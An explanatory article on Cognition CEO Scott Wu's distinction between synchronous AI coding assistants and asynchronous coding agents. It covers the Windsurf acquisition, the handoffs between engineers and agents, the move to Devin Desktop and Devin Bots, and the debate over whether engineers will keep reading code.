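# Scott Wu on asynchronous coding agents and synchronous coding assistants

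## What are the two ways of coding with AI that Scott Wu distinguishes?

Scott Wu is the cofounder and chief executive of Cognition, which makes AI tools for writing software. He sorts such tools into two kinds. A synchronous assistant works with an engineer in real time, and the engineer sees or steers each step. An asynchronous agent takes a whole task, works on it unattended, and returns a result for review. Cognition sells both kinds, so Wu has a stake in how people see each of them.

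Wu grew up in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and won three gold medals in a row at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, earning a perfect score the last time. He left Harvard without a degree, started a professional-networking company called Lunchclub in 2017, and founded Cognition with Steven Hao and Walden Yan in late 2023, according to AI Engineer's *Scott Wu*, a conference profile. In December 2026 Cognition (2026) announced that investors had valued it at $78 billion and that its revenue was running at more than $1.4 billion a year.

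Its best-known product is Devin, an autonomous coding agent. The language model inside an agent chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result and chooses again, until the task is finished or the agent gets stuck. Devin launched in March 2024. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) describes an agent with its own command line, code editor and web browser in an isolated computing environment. Wu reported that Devin resolved 13.86 percent of a sample from SWE-bench, a test made of real issues in open-source projects, where the previous best was 1.96 percent. Devin failed on about six issues in seven, so handing over a task and walking away was still mostly a plan in 2024.

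Windsurf is a code editor with AI built in. It is an integrated development environment (IDE), a program in which programmers write, run and inspect code. Its Tab feature suggests the next stretch of code as the engineer types, and its Cascade feature is an agent that makes changes inside the editor. Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf in July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025). It replaced Windsurf with Devin Desktop in June 2026.

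### The two modes

Wu set out the distinction in two podcast interviews in 2025. In August he told John Collison, cofounder of the payments company Stripe, on Cheeky Pint that the earlier style of AI coding took place inside the IDE, with GitHub Copilot as its best-known example. Such tools make engineers "a little bit faster" while they type. Wu called working with Devin an "async experience". Someone on a team tags Devin on a ticket, a written request to fix a bug or add a feature, much as they would assign it to a colleague. They can do this in the chat program Slack, in trackers such as Linear and Jira, or in the editor. Devin then writes the change and submits it as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that someone reviews before it joins the main code.

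In Stripe's *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on the evolution of AI coding agents*, an edited excerpt from the same conversation, Wu says Devin works at "a ticket level or a project level". At the time, he rated it as a junior engineer. Customers mostly gave it small bugs, simple features and the tedious jobs that take up an engineer's week, such as writing tests or moving old code to a newer version of a framework.

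The unit of work also affects what a company can measure. A company might count 238 accepted suggestions in its editor logs for a week (Wu's illustrative figure), but nobody can say how many hours they saved. If an agent does a migration, the company can compare the hours it expected the migration to take with the hours its engineers spent reviewing the agent's pull requests. Wu concluded that the move to agents would make productivity gains easier to prove. He sells agents, so this conclusion serves his interests, though he also said that people underrate what IDE tools contribute.

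Wu made the same distinction on 24 September 2025 in an interview with Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every. He said the older tools help an engineer whose "hands are on the keyboard", while the newer ones run in the background and take on full tasks (Every's transcript, *Cognition’s CEO on What Comes After Code*).

Other companies make much the same distinction. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, Hanson Wang and Alexander Embiricos of OpenAI's Codex team describe a shift from pairing with AI to delegating to it. Their agent works alone for up to 30 minutes and produces full pull requests. Wu's company and OpenAI agree here and both sell coding agents, but they compete with each other.

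### A spectrum from Tab to Devin

Collison questioned the division. He said that Copilot, the AI editor Cursor and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, were not fully synchronous even in 2025, because an engineer typed a prompt and the tool then worked on its own. Perhaps, he suggested, every tool would end up synchronous when it could answer instantly and asynchronous when it couldn't. Wu replied only that both experiences would continue for a while. He gave a better answer a month later, when Shipper asked him where Claude Code belonged and he said it is "all a spectrum". Tools along the spectrum differ in how much they do before a person looks again.

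Tab completion is at the synchronous end. The engineer still decides every line, and Tab speeds up the typing. Wu compared it to speculative decoding, a technique for making language models run faster. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a large model needs a full, slow pass through its network for each one. But it can check several proposed tokens in a single pass. So a small, fast model drafts a few tokens, and the large model compares them with what it would have written. The large model keeps everything before the first token it rejects and replaces that token with its own. Then the small model starts drafting again.

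The gain depends on how good the guesses are. Suppose the small model drafts four tokens at a time and each has an independent chance *p* of passing the check. Each pass of the large model then yields on average 1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + *p*⁴ tokens, including the one the large model adds. That is about 3.4 tokens when *p* is 80 percent and 1.9 when *p* is 50 percent.

In Wu's comparison, the human is the large model, "the most expensive one to call", and Tab is the small one. Autocomplete can therefore be worth having even when many of its guesses are wrong, because the engineer can reject a bad guess at a glance. The comparison is a little generous to the human, though. In standard speculative decoding, the check guarantees that the output is statistically the same as if the large model had written everything alone, whereas a tired engineer may well accept a plausible line that they would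 never have written.

Cascade is further along and can take several steps on one instruction while the engineer follows in the editor. Wu placed Claude Code near Cascade, "a bit closer to a synchronous agent", because its users are meant to check in with it more closely than Devin's users do and because it did not take a task all the way to the end. By his account, it did not create pull requests or work with all of a company's other systems, and it usually did not test all the code.

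Wu was classifying a competitor's product, Claude Code. In his next question, Shipper told him that everyone at Every had switched to it from Cursor and Windsurf almost overnight. The second reason described Claude Code as it was in September 2025. Cole Murray, a consultant who built an open-source coding agent called OpenInspect, says in Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, a 2026 podcast interview, that the models of around December 2025 could go from a good written specification to a completed pull request with very little friction. After that, the model's ability was less and less the reason Claude Code stayed near the synchronous end.

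Devin is at the asynchronous end. It has its own machine, where it sets up a copy of the code, runs the tests and prepares the pull request. But the mode also depends partly on how a person uses the tool. In his launch post, Wu described Devin as equally ready to build alongside an engineer or to finish tasks independently, reporting progress in real time and taking feedback along the way. Cognition has since moved further toward asynchronous work with Devin Bots, which can oversee software projects for days or weeks, as Shao reported in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (2026).

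Wu places these tools on a spectrum, with the same engineer using all of them at once. The hosts of Latent Space instead sort them into three "waves", a word that suggests each kind replaces the one before: autocomplete, then local agents such as Claude Code and Windsurf, then asynchronous agents.

### Four separate choices

Much of the excitement about Claude Code was about the command line, because its users type instructions into a terminal, a plain text window, and hardly touch an editor. Wu doubted that this was the important part, and cared more about what a tool does and how people expect to work with it. People at Cognition had debated whether Devin should be used in the IDE, in Slack or in its own web app. They settled on the answer that "the form factor is just a software engineer", which Wu admitted was close to a non-answer.

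He then listed four choices that the makers of a coding tool face. The tool can be synchronous or asynchronous, run locally on the engineer's machine or remotely, sit inside the IDE or elsewhere, and serve one user or several. Two options for each choice already give sixteen combinations, and Wu regarded Devin, Windsurf and Claude Code as three of many possible designs.

These are four separate choices, although Devin differs from Tab on all of them. An engineer can call Devin from inside the IDE, and it will still work remotely and unwatched. An agent on a laptop can also work unwatched, as long as the laptop stays on. Murray's clients found that serving several users is a separate matter too. A product manager would start a Claude session from Slack and then want an engineer to step in, but the engineer couldn't see the session, so somebody had to copy the text out by hand.

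Shipper thought running locally was crucial to Claude Code's appeal, because an agent that could run commands on his own computer was easier to extend and customize than one in an environment he did not fully control. Wu described Claude Code as taking control of the engineer's computer, whereas Devin is like a software engineer at the next desk with its own computer.

Wu ranked the tools only by how asynchronous they are. The other placements below are based on how he, Collison and Shipper described the products in 2025. The last column is the most approximate. Devin counts as a tool for several people because a team can tag it in a shared Slack conversation.

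| Tool | Synchronous or asynchronous | Where it works | Where engineers reach it | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tab | Synchronous, line by line | Engineer's machine | Inside the IDE | One |
| Cascade | Nearer synchronous, several steps at a time | Engineer's machine | Inside the IDE | One |
| Claude Code | Nearer synchronous, with regular check-ins | Engineer's machine | Terminal | One |
| Devin | Asynchronous | Its own remote machine | Slack, Linear, Jira or the IDE | Several |

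### What Devin needs before it can work alone

Shipper asked what Cognition gave up by positioning Devin as it did. Wu called Devin "the highest power experience" for many deep tasks but conceded that it takes real effort to set up, "almost like onboarding a software engineer". Customers have to configure Devin's virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud, to run their code. Devin also builds up notes on how to do particular tasks, and Cognition's software builds a map of the code base for Devin to search. Devin can then run the program and learn how to test its own changes. Wu claimed that, after this setup, Devin could do many tasks that "basically nothing else out there" could do, but he offered no comparison to support this.

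Windsurf took much less effort to start using. An engineer could download it and get some use out of it straight away. Wu said Cognition had been looking for a more accessible product before the chance to buy Windsurf came up.

The setup work explains why he recommended Devin for repetitive work and for large code bases. A company does most of it once and benefits on every later task. The productivity calculations that Wu gave Collison should also include setup time. He compared the hours a migration takes with the five minutes it takes to review a pull request, but left out the time spent preparing Devin. That omission hardly matters across thousands of similar files, but for one small bug in a new code base, the preparation could easily take longer than the fix.

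Later accounts support the concession. Walden Yan, Wu's cofounder, told Latent Space in 2026 that setting up customers' code for Devin had been "a perennial problem since the start of the company". Murray, whose free software is an alternative to Devin, called it the hardest part, though he earns money helping teams with it. Many of the teams he sees have no proper setup even for their own staff. New engineers have to ask a colleague for the passwords, which an agent can't do.

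Yan also explained why Devin needs a full virtual machine rather than a container, a cheaper, lighter package that holds a program and its dependencies. Many companies' applications already run in containers, so an agent in a container would have to run other containers inside it, and Yan does not regard a container as a true security boundary anyway. To test a change that touches both the web page and the server behind it, the agent also has to start both with the right version of the code. It may then need to log in as an administrator or switch on a hidden feature before it can see whether the change works. Engineers who use an assistant in their own editor have usually set all this up on their laptops already, which is a large part of why the assistant is useful on the first day.

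People need onboarding as well. Wu said that engineers have to learn how to work with asynchronous agents, and Yan described sending Cognition's own engineers into large companies to set up integrations and teach their staff. In November 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey agreed to help sell Devin to such companies. *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies* (Dina, 2026) quotes McKinsey as saying that scaling Devin across 2,000 developers is "a completely different thing". McKinsey makes money by helping companies with that kind of difficulty, but Wu had said much the same a year earlier, against his own commercial interest.

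## Why did Wu argue that engineers need both modes, and how should they be joined?

In Every's transcript, Wu told Shipper that agents can finish some tasks entirely on their own, while others need the engineer "at the wheel". Until agents can handle everything, he argued, an engineer will want agents for the tasks they can finish and an IDE for the rest. He guessed that this would stay true for about three years.

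Both premises are empirical. The claim that agents can finish some tasks alone was poorly supported in 2024, when Devin failed most of its test issues, but is much better supported now. The claim that other tasks need a person could become false, and Wu made his argument conditional on it, so an agent that could handle everything would defeat the argument.

The argument also has an unstated premise that tasks needing a person need a different tool. If Devin could stop at the right moment, ask a good question and show the relevant code, the engineer would be in control without opening a separate editor. Collison hinted at something like this when he asked whether the distinction would last, and nothing in Wu's argument rules it out.

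Wu bases his view that some work needs a person on the distinction the computer scientist Fred Brooks drew in 1986 between essential and accidental complexity in software. Essential complexity is the logic of what a program should do, and accidental complexity is everything else that engineers must deal with to make it run. On Cheeky Pint, Wu gave the example of an account whose balance falls below zero. Somebody has to decide whether the program shows an error or does something else, and that decision is part of the essential complexity. But the standard code for creating, reading, updating and deleting records involves no real decision, so an engineer can hand it off.

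Wu estimated, without giving a source, that engineers spend 80 or 90 percent of their time on routine implementation, which would limit how much time agents can save. If routine work takes a fraction *r* of an engineer's time and agents take over all of it, the engineer finishes projects 1/(1 − *r*) times as fast, which is five times as fast at 80 percent and ten times at 90. If checking the agents' work takes a tenth as long as doing it would have, the gain at 80 percent falls to 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times. The engineer spends all the remaining time deciding and reviewing, which Wu regards as synchronous work. Better agents therefore make synchronous work a larger share of the engineer's day, at least until they can make the decisions too.

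By 2026 engineers at Cognition were doing much less by hand. Devin's share of commits (saved changes to code) in the company's repositories had risen from 16 to 80 percent, according to Latent Space. Joe Lonsdale, whose firm 8VC has invested in Cognition, reported after interviewing Wu that the company's engineers no longer write code. Cognition gains from advertising such figures, and a commit count treats a corrected typo the same as a redesign. Even if the figures are right, engineers who don't type code can still decide what an agent should build, which is enough to support Wu's premise, though it is less clear that they need an IDE to do it.

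### One feature, from plan to review

Wu explained to Shipper how the two modes might fit together, using the example of a new feature that treats three groups of users differently. Users in group X already have something similar, so the team must replace it in the interface. The feature is new to users in group Y, so the product should walk them through it. Wu was improvising and never said what happens to group Z, which is the kind of gap planning is supposed to catch.

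In his version, the engineer plans by talking with the agent live. The agent looks through the code and asks how to handle each edge case it finds, and the engineer decides. They then write a specification of what to build and how. The agent writes and tests the code alone, and the engineer comes back to read the diffs, which show the changes line by line.

Work passes between engineer and agent at several points, called handoffs. Wu described the stages but not what has to cross at each handoff. For his example, it would be roughly this:

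| Handoff | When | What must pass across |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer to agent | After planning and specification | A rule for each group and the reasons for it, the relevant code found during planning, the current state of the code, and tests that define "finished" |
| Agent to engineer | After coding and testing | The diffs, test results for each group, and any choices the agent made that the specification did not settle |
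| Engineer to agent | After review, if the work needs changes | Comments, changed rules, and any edits the engineer made by hand |

The reasons for a design choice are easy to lose. Suppose the engineer rejects a simpler design during planning because it would delete the saved settings of users in group X. If the specification records only the chosen design, an agent that gets stuck later may well go back to the rejected one. The risk is greater when one agent helps with the plan in the editor and another writes the code in the cloud, because the cloud agent has only what somebody passed to it.

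Wu was too optimistic when he said that the engineer doesn't have to be involved in the implementation once the details are settled. Many details, such as the negative balance, come up only when someone writes the code. A few weeks earlier he had told TBPN, a live technology talk show, that engineers starting a large project don't yet know all the trade-offs they will want to make. An agent working alone will therefore run into decisions that nobody has made. It can guess and report the guess, or it can stop and ask, which brings the engineer back early.

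Wu expected people to switch modes more than once. He told TBPN that harder tasks call for more switching, partly because there is more to review. If so, better agents could lead to more handoffs for a while, as people give them harder work.

After more than two months of owning both an editor and an agent, Wu told Every that how to sort tasks between the tools, and how to use several of them on one complex task, was "a pretty unanswered question". How engineers should move between the modes was also still open.

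### The Windsurf deal

OpenAI had planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, but the deal collapsed in July 2025. Google then licensed Windsurf's technology for $2.4 billion and hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, its cofounder Douglas Chen and some of its key engineers, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Cognition bought the rest of the company.

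Wu told Cheeky Pint that he heard about the Google deal on a Friday, when everyone else did. Cognition contacted Windsurf's new leaders that evening without an introduction, reached a handshake agreement on Saturday and signed at nine on Monday morning, 14 July. Both sides thought even Thursday would be too late, because customers would cancel and employees would start interviewing elsewhere.

The purchase covered Windsurf's intellectual property, product, trademark and remaining staff, according to its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025). The companies did not disclose the price, but the episode notes for 20VC's *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on Acquiring Windsurf* (2025) put it at $220 million. SiliconANGLE reported that Wu's announcement, *Cognition's acquisition of Windsurf*, gave Windsurf's annualized sales as $82 million and its daily users as hundreds of thousands. Built In's *Windsurf Joins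 Cognition After Google Hires CEO in $2.4B Deal* adds that Cognition gained more than 350 business customers and access to Anthropic's latest Claude models through Windsurf's editor.

Jeff Wang, Windsurf's interim chief executive, described how the products would work together in a note to staff. An engineer would plan a task in Windsurf using Devin's knowledge of the code base, delegate parts of it to a team of Devins, and do the hardest parts themselves with Tab and Cascade. The work would then be "stitched back together" in the same environment, Wang wrote in *The Next Chapter*. In a joint video, Wu and Wang described developers planning, delegating and reviewing pull requests in a single interface, according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin*.

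In Wang's workflow, the engineer decides and reviews, as in Wu's feature example, but also writes the most difficult code while several agents write the rest. That makes reassembly harder than Wang's phrase suggests. In the feature example, one Devin might handle group X while another handles group Y, and both might change the code that assigns users to groups. Git, the usual system for tracking versions of code, will flag a conflict if they edit the same lines, but not if they edit different lines based on incompatible assumptions about what a group is. Somebody has to catch that when dividing up the task or putting it back together.

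### Did the argument come before the purchase?

Wu gave these interviews in August and September 2025, after buying Windsurf, so he may have made the argument to fit the purchase.

Cognition was already selling much of this idea three months before it had any chance to buy Windsurf. On 3 April 2025 it released what it called an "agent-native IDE", one built around agents, in which engineers could plan with Devin, delegate work to it, review the results and make corrections by hand. In *Devin 2.0* (2025), Cognition wrote that working out exactly what a task involves can take as long as doing it. Devin would therefore research the code and propose a plan within seconds, and the engineer could change the plan before Devin started work alone. Engineers could run several Devins at once, each with its own cloud-based IDE, and step in to steer them or edit their code using familiar shortcuts.

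This is good evidence that Wu's company believed in moving between the modes, but weaker evidence that engineers need two products, because Devin 2.0 put synchronous work inside the asynchronous product. SiliconANGLE's report on that release describes the user as overseeing the Devins, which is a different job from writing code in an ordinary editor.

Wu said that Cognition had been discussing more synchronous products before the deal. He also told Collison, "We weren't going to build an IDE entirely", because a couple of companies already had one. He made both remarks after the purchase, when it suited him to say that the plan came first, but the one about the IDE is more believable because it is slightly awkward for him. It suggests that Cognition wanted better synchronous features but did not think it needed an entire editor of its own.

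When Collison asked about the speed of the decision, Wu talked mostly about staff. Cognition had about 35 people before the deal, roughly 19 of them in core engineering, and had fallen behind in hiring for other roles. Windsurf had lost its core research and product engineers to Google but still had its sales, marketing, finance and operations teams, along with the engineers who worked with business customers. Each company largely had the staff the other lacked. Wu said more about how the products complemented each other only after Collison had summed up the business case.

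So the purchase probably did not lead Wu to invent the argument, but it may well have strengthened one part of it, the claim that engineers need a full IDE alongside the agent.

He also gave Shipper a commercial reason for keeping Windsurf: new customers could learn to work with Cascade and then move on to asynchronous work. This fits awkwardly with his main argument, which implies that even an expert at delegating still needs the editor for tasks that require a person. If the editor is mostly where people learn to delegate, they will need it less as they improve.

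### If agents become fast enough to watch

One of TBPN's hosts raised an objection on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. People give Devin a task and do something else because Devin takes a while. If models keep getting faster, an engineer might instead watch the agent and work with it in real time, and the asynchronous mode would lose much of its purpose.

Wu replied that generating text takes only part of Devin's time. Devin also has to install packages, run tests and open the web page it is changing, and a faster model doesn't speed up any of these. He added that an agent could use the extra speed to think more about a problem in the same time. He thought synchronous tools such as Cascade would gain the most from speed.

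Later in 2025, Cognition released SWE-1.5, a coding model that it described as 13 times faster than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. If a task took 20 minutes, with 15 spent generating text and five spent running commands, a speedup of that size would cut it to a little over six minutes. Even if the model generated text instantly, the task would still take five minutes because the commands would run no faster.

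The reply shows that some waiting will remain, but not that it will always be long enough for the engineer to leave. If the commands take 20 seconds, most people will stay and watch. Engineers can also speed up the commands, as Cognition's own researchers have shown. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025) reported in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* that the company's agents often spent more than 60 percent of their first turn looking for relevant code, commonly in 10 to 20 successive rounds of searching. The researchers trained models to run up to eight searches at once and finish within four rounds. In the company's tests on difficult SWE-bench tasks, Cascade with these models solved as many tasks as before in significantly less time.

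The same post warns against the "Semi-Async Valley of Death", a term that Graphcoder's *Bridging the semi-async valley of death* credits to swyx, a host of Latent Space and one of the post's coauthors. Engineers stay absorbed in the work if an agent answers within about five seconds, and they can do something else if it takes several minutes. Anything in between is too slow to hold their attention but too quick to make switching tasks worthwhile, so they sit and wait.

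Pan and colleagues estimate that the chance of breaking an engineer's concentration "geometrically increases 10%" with every second of waiting, but they don't give a full formula or any data. If they mean that each second carries a 10 percent chance of breaking concentration, the chance after *n* seconds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65 percent after ten seconds and 96 percent after thirty. Even at their five-second target, which they call arbitrary, engineers would lose concentration 41 percent of the time.

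The valley gives Wu a better reason for having two modes than the one he gave Shipper, because it depends on human attention as well as on what agents can do. It also implies that tools in the middle of his spectrum should be unpleasant to use, yet everyone at Every had just switched to Claude Code, which he placed somewhere in the middle. The valley may still be real, because Shipper said that such agents could already run for 10 to 20 minutes at a time, long enough for the user to do something else. But Claude Code's popularity suggests that people will put up with awkward waits when the results are good.

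A simpler answer to the TBPN objection is that people delegate to save attention as well as to avoid waiting. An engineer with ten bugs to fix may not want to watch ten agents, even if each needs only a minute. Cognition wrote in *Windsurf 2.0* (2026) that by April 2026 the best engineers were running dozens of agents in parallel, and that the more agents they managed, the faster they reached the limits of their own attention and working memory. Faster models would not raise those limits, and would give the engineers finished work to check sooner.

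## Did the two products merge as Wu expected?

By June 2026, the two products had largely merged in the sense that a single product offered both modes. "Merge" could also mean that agents would eventually replace the code editor. That had not happened, but Wu's own dates for it were still in the future.

In a joint video in July 2025, Wu and Wang said they would start by putting Devin inside Windsurf's editor, VentureBeat reported. Wu was less specific two months later, when he told Shipper that coding tools would probably connect to more of the places where engineers already work, so that people could "call them from anywhere", and that a full "suite" should offer many different experiences (Every's transcript). Such a suite could be one program or several.

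### Wu's dated forecasts

On Cheeky Pint in August 2025, Collison asked Wu when he would hire his last human engineer. In Stripe's excerpt, Wu instead predicted that in "two, three, or four years" people would stop using code as the main interface, and being an engineer would mean telling the computer what to do. Collison asked whether engineers would then no longer look at code, just as they don't look at assembly (the low-level instructions underneath ordinary programs) today. Wu said "Exactly", at least "in the majority of circumstances". He expected the world to have far more software engineers by then, because demand for software never seems to run out.

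In September Wu told Shipper that IDEs and agents would exist side by side "for about three years or so". After that, he expected engineers to be "dictating what you want to some kind of agent form factor".

Counting from the interviews, the August forecast is for some time between August 2027 and August 2029, and the September one is for around September 2028. The two forecasts are compatible but are about different things. For example, an engineer could keep an IDE open for its terminal and testing tools while hardly reading the code in it.

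By February 2026 Wu had a shorter timetable for his own editor, Windsurf. According to TBPN Digest's *Cognition's Scott Wu* (2026), a summary of another TBPN interview, he expected its interface to move from code files to specifications, design documents and diagrams within one to two years. He called this English as the source of truth. A source of truth is the version that takes effect when two versions disagree, and in software that is currently the code. If the specification forbids negative balances but the code allows them, customers can still have them. With English as the source of truth, engineers would maintain the specification and agents would update the code to match it.

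Wu told Shipper that people have to draw a line somewhere between an IDE and an agent, which makes his three-year forecast hard to judge. Cognition's next big release was itself hard to classify as one or the other.

### From Windsurf to Devin Desktop

After the July 2025 deal, Windsurf's team tried to reassure its users. Agrawal wrote in *Our Commitment to Windsurf* that it would remain "the Windsurf you know and love". It would continue as a standalone product, nobody would have to adopt Devin, and support for plugins would not change. Agrawal also promised "seamless handoffs", in which an engineer would start a complex refactor in Windsurf and pass the repetitive parts to Devin. These promises were in tension from the start, because every good handoff would make the two products less separate.

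The two products stayed mostly separate for several months. In March 2026, Cognition released a feature that let one Devin manage others. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes how the main Devin divides a large task and gives each piece to another Devin with its own virtual machine. The main Devin then monitors their progress, resolves conflicts and compiles the results. Under Wang's 2025 plan, the pieces were to be combined in the engineer's own environment, but now an agent did much of that before the engineer saw anything.

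Windsurf 2.0 followed on 15 April and put Devin inside the editor. Cognition's *Devin in Windsurf* (2026) describes different jobs for local agents, which stop when the laptop closes, and cloud agents, which keep running. The engineer would plan and prototype with a local agent, then send the plan to Devin with one click. Devin would write and test the code, and the engineer would review the pull request in Windsurf and pass any touch-ups to the local agent.

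This is close to the cycle Wu improvised for Shipper seven months earlier, with a button added for the first handoff. But Cognition did not explain what else is sent with the plan.

On 2 June 2026 Windsurf became Devin Desktop through an automatic update. Its default screen, the Agent Command Center, is a Kanban board that shows each agent session, local or cloud, as a card sorted by status. The Spaces feature groups related sessions, files and pull requests so that agents can share context. Cognition's *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop* (2026) also announced Devin Local, a replacement for Cascade that the company had rewritten from scratch and said used up to 30 percent fewer tokens.

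Besides joining Windsurf to Devin, the product could run competitors' agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Agent, through an open standard called the Agent Client Protocol. Engineers could manage all of them from the same board.

Cognition insisted that Devin Desktop was a "full IDE with an agent manager built in" and not the reverse. But its *Devin Desktop FAQ* called the same program a command center for teams of agents, where the company expected developers to spend more than 90 percent of their days. Both descriptions are accurate, so if engineers work in a program like this in 2028, Wu could say either that the IDE survived or that the agent interface replaced it.

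Sacra, a company research firm, notes that Cursor also came to offer both kinds of product, but in the opposite order, starting as an AI editor and expanding into cloud agents.

### What became of the 2025 promises

Windsurf lasted less than eleven months as a separate brand after the purchase. "Today we are saying goodbye to Windsurf", Wang wrote in a note that Messina reposted in *RIP Windsurf*. Wang explained that the team needed a more focused goal, and pointed out that the Windsurf name was less than a year and a half old.

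| Promise in 2025 | Outcome by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Windsurf stays a standalone product in its familiar form | Cognition dropped the name and made the agent board the default screen, but kept the full editor, its extensions and its settings |
| Nobody has to adopt Devin | Users can work with local agents only, and Cognition sells the cloud agent separately, but the main local agent is now a Devin too |
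| Plugin support stays unchanged | Cognition put the Windsurf plugin for JetBrains editors into maintenance mode and warned that newer JetBrains releases can break it |
| Engineers can hand work from Windsurf to Devin | Windsurf 2.0 added one-click delegation |
| The two tools share context | Devin Desktop added Spaces |

Cognition broke the promise about plugins but in substance kept the one about Devin, since nobody has to send work to the cloud. The promise of a standalone product is harder to judge. An engineer who ignores the board can still open the editor and work much as before, on the same plan at the same price. But Agrawal had promised the product as users knew it, and Cognition had reorganized it around managing agents.

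The FAQ also included the claim that "only the name and branding are changing", which understated the changes. According to the same document, Devin Local replaces Cascade's memories and workflows with features called rules and skills. Cognition planned to keep Cascade itself available only until July.

So the modes merged more completely than Windsurf's users had been told to expect. This outcome fits the single interface Wu and Wang described in the July 2025 video better than it fits Agrawal's reassurances.

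### Devin Bots and the way out of the editor

Devin Bots, launched on 17 November 2026, take on whole projects. According to Shao, a Bot asked for an Android version of an iPhone app divides up the work, assigns it to Devin agents and keeps updating the Android app as the iPhone version changes. Cognition built its own Android app this way. AI Engineer's *AI software engineering agents* describes how the company's Bot filed tickets, gave each one to a Devin and merged the changes that passed automated checks and code review, within limits that engineers set.

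A Bot joins a team's Slack as a member and contacts people when it gets stuck or needs a decision. Colleagues can also reach it over iMessage, and an engineer can ask it for a video of it testing its work. Someone could therefore direct a project for weeks while rarely opening Devin Desktop. Wu told Shao that the direction was "self-driving software", with people choosing the destination.

This brings the second kind of merger closer but complicates the first. In June, Cognition had put everything on one screen, and five months later it was adding ways to work elsewhere. Wu said people need more ways to direct more capable models and inspect their results, much as colleagues use whiteboards and scratch paper as well as conversation. This approach is closer to the suite he described to Shipper, with tools that people can call from anywhere, than to the single interface in the video.

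The cycle of planning, delegating and reviewing now also happens between agents, though Wu had given the planning and reviewing to the engineer. In September 2026 Cognition added Fusion to Devin Desktop, in which a lead agent plans and reviews while a cheaper agent writes the code and runs the tests. The two exchange task briefs and feedback, and the lead can take over if the work needs more investigation.

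Cognition said that use of Bots among dozens of early customers grew tenfold in two weeks. Such growth is easy from a very small start, and it is weak evidence of how much work the Bots finished.

### Who writes the code at Cognition

Wu told TBPN in February 2026 that Cognition's engineers had stopped typing code about four to five months earlier, between late September and late October 2025. The change came within about a month of Wu's interview with Shipper, published on 24 September, in which he forecast that IDEs and agents would coexist for three years.

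Devin's share of the company's commits rose from 16 percent in January 2026 to 80 percent in March, according to the chart that Yan discussed with Latent Space. If Wu is right that engineers had already stopped typing code, most of the other 84 percent in January must have come from other AI tools, presumably agents that engineers ran on their own machines. The rise would then mostly reflect engineers switching from local agents to a cloud agent, which is a move from the middle of Wu's spectrum toward its asynchronous end.

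Yan also said that Devin's merged pull requests had grown sevenfold over two or three months, while the number of engineers had grown by about 10 percent. These figures allow a rough estimate of total output. If Devin made 16 of 100 commits in January, and its commits also grew sevenfold by March, it would have made 112 that month. If those were 80 percent of all commits, the total would have been 140, and commits not made by Devin would have fallen from 84 to 28. Total commits would have risen by 40 percent, or about 27 percent per engineer. That is a large gain for one quarter, but much smaller than sevenfold, because Devin had mostly taken over work that other tools were already doing.

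Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (27 May 2026) reports that 89 percent of the code committed by the company's engineers came from Devin and the rest from local agents in Windsurf. The synchronous side therefore still accounted for about a ninth of the code, even though Cognition had strong reasons to delegate as much as it could. These figures leave no share for code typed by hand, but a commit doesn't record how much an engineer contributed to it. An engineer might correct three lines by hand and then ask an agent to commit the change.

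All these numbers come from Cognition, which published the May figure in the same post that announced a funding round of more than $1 billion. Even if they are exact, they cover an unusually favorable case. Cognition's engineers build Devin, so they know how it behaves and can fix whatever stops it from working. The company was also less than three years old, and its code presumably had few of the unexpected quirks that build up in a bank's systems over decades of maintenance.

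There is less evidence about other companies. Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, told investors in October 2026 that 14,000 of the bank's engineers used Devin, according to Shao. That shows wide adoption, but an engineer who delegates one bug a month may count as a user, and Fraser did not say what share of the bank's code Devin wrote. At the launch of Devin Desktop, Cognition quoted Ciprian Nechita, a senior IT architect at the insurer Intact Financial, who praised the product for work that benefits from a "more hands-on environment" and said this suited how many of Intact's developers were working. Nechita was praising synchronous use, and Cognition chose the quotation, which suggests that it considered such use a selling point.

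### Will engineers still read code?

Wu expects engineers to mostly stop both writing and reading code. Nathan Sobo, who founded the code editor Zed and earlier helped build the editor Atom at GitHub, thinks they will still have to read it. Sobo sells an editor, so his commercial interest in the answer is at least as clear as Wu's.

In Sequoia Capital's *Why IDEs Won't Die in the Age of AI Coding*, Sobo argues that the IDE can disappear only if people no longer need to deal with source code. When he used Claude Code, it showed him its changes in excerpts of about ten lines. To judge a change, he wanted to see the code around it and everything it connected to, so he had to open an editor. He regards source code as a language meant for people, and the most precise one available for describing what a program does. Sometimes it is also the shortest. For example, an engineer who wants a data structure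 with four particular fields can type it about as quickly as describe it.

The two views differ most on the comparison with assembly. Engineers could stop reading assembly because a compiler, the program that translates their code into it, reliably preserves what the code means. But many different programs would satisfy the same English specification, and the agent picks one of them. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but they will still have to fill in whatever the specification leaves out.

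Wu's answer, in TBPN Digest's summary, is that engineers will review decisions and the product's behavior instead of hunting for bugs in code. That works well for anything they can see, such as what happens when they try to overdraw a test account. But if the program checks the balance and subtracts the money in two separate steps, two simultaneous withdrawals could both pass the check and take the account below zero. A careful reader of the code might spot this bug in a minute, but someone trying out the product would probably never notice it.

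The weakest point in Sobo's case is that the reader could be another agent. He shows that someone or something has to examine the code, but not quite that a person must. He makes an exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI), after which he thinks people won't be doing many kinds of work at all. This exception doesn't help much in settling the matter, since Wu told Shipper, only half joking, that AGI had already arrived.

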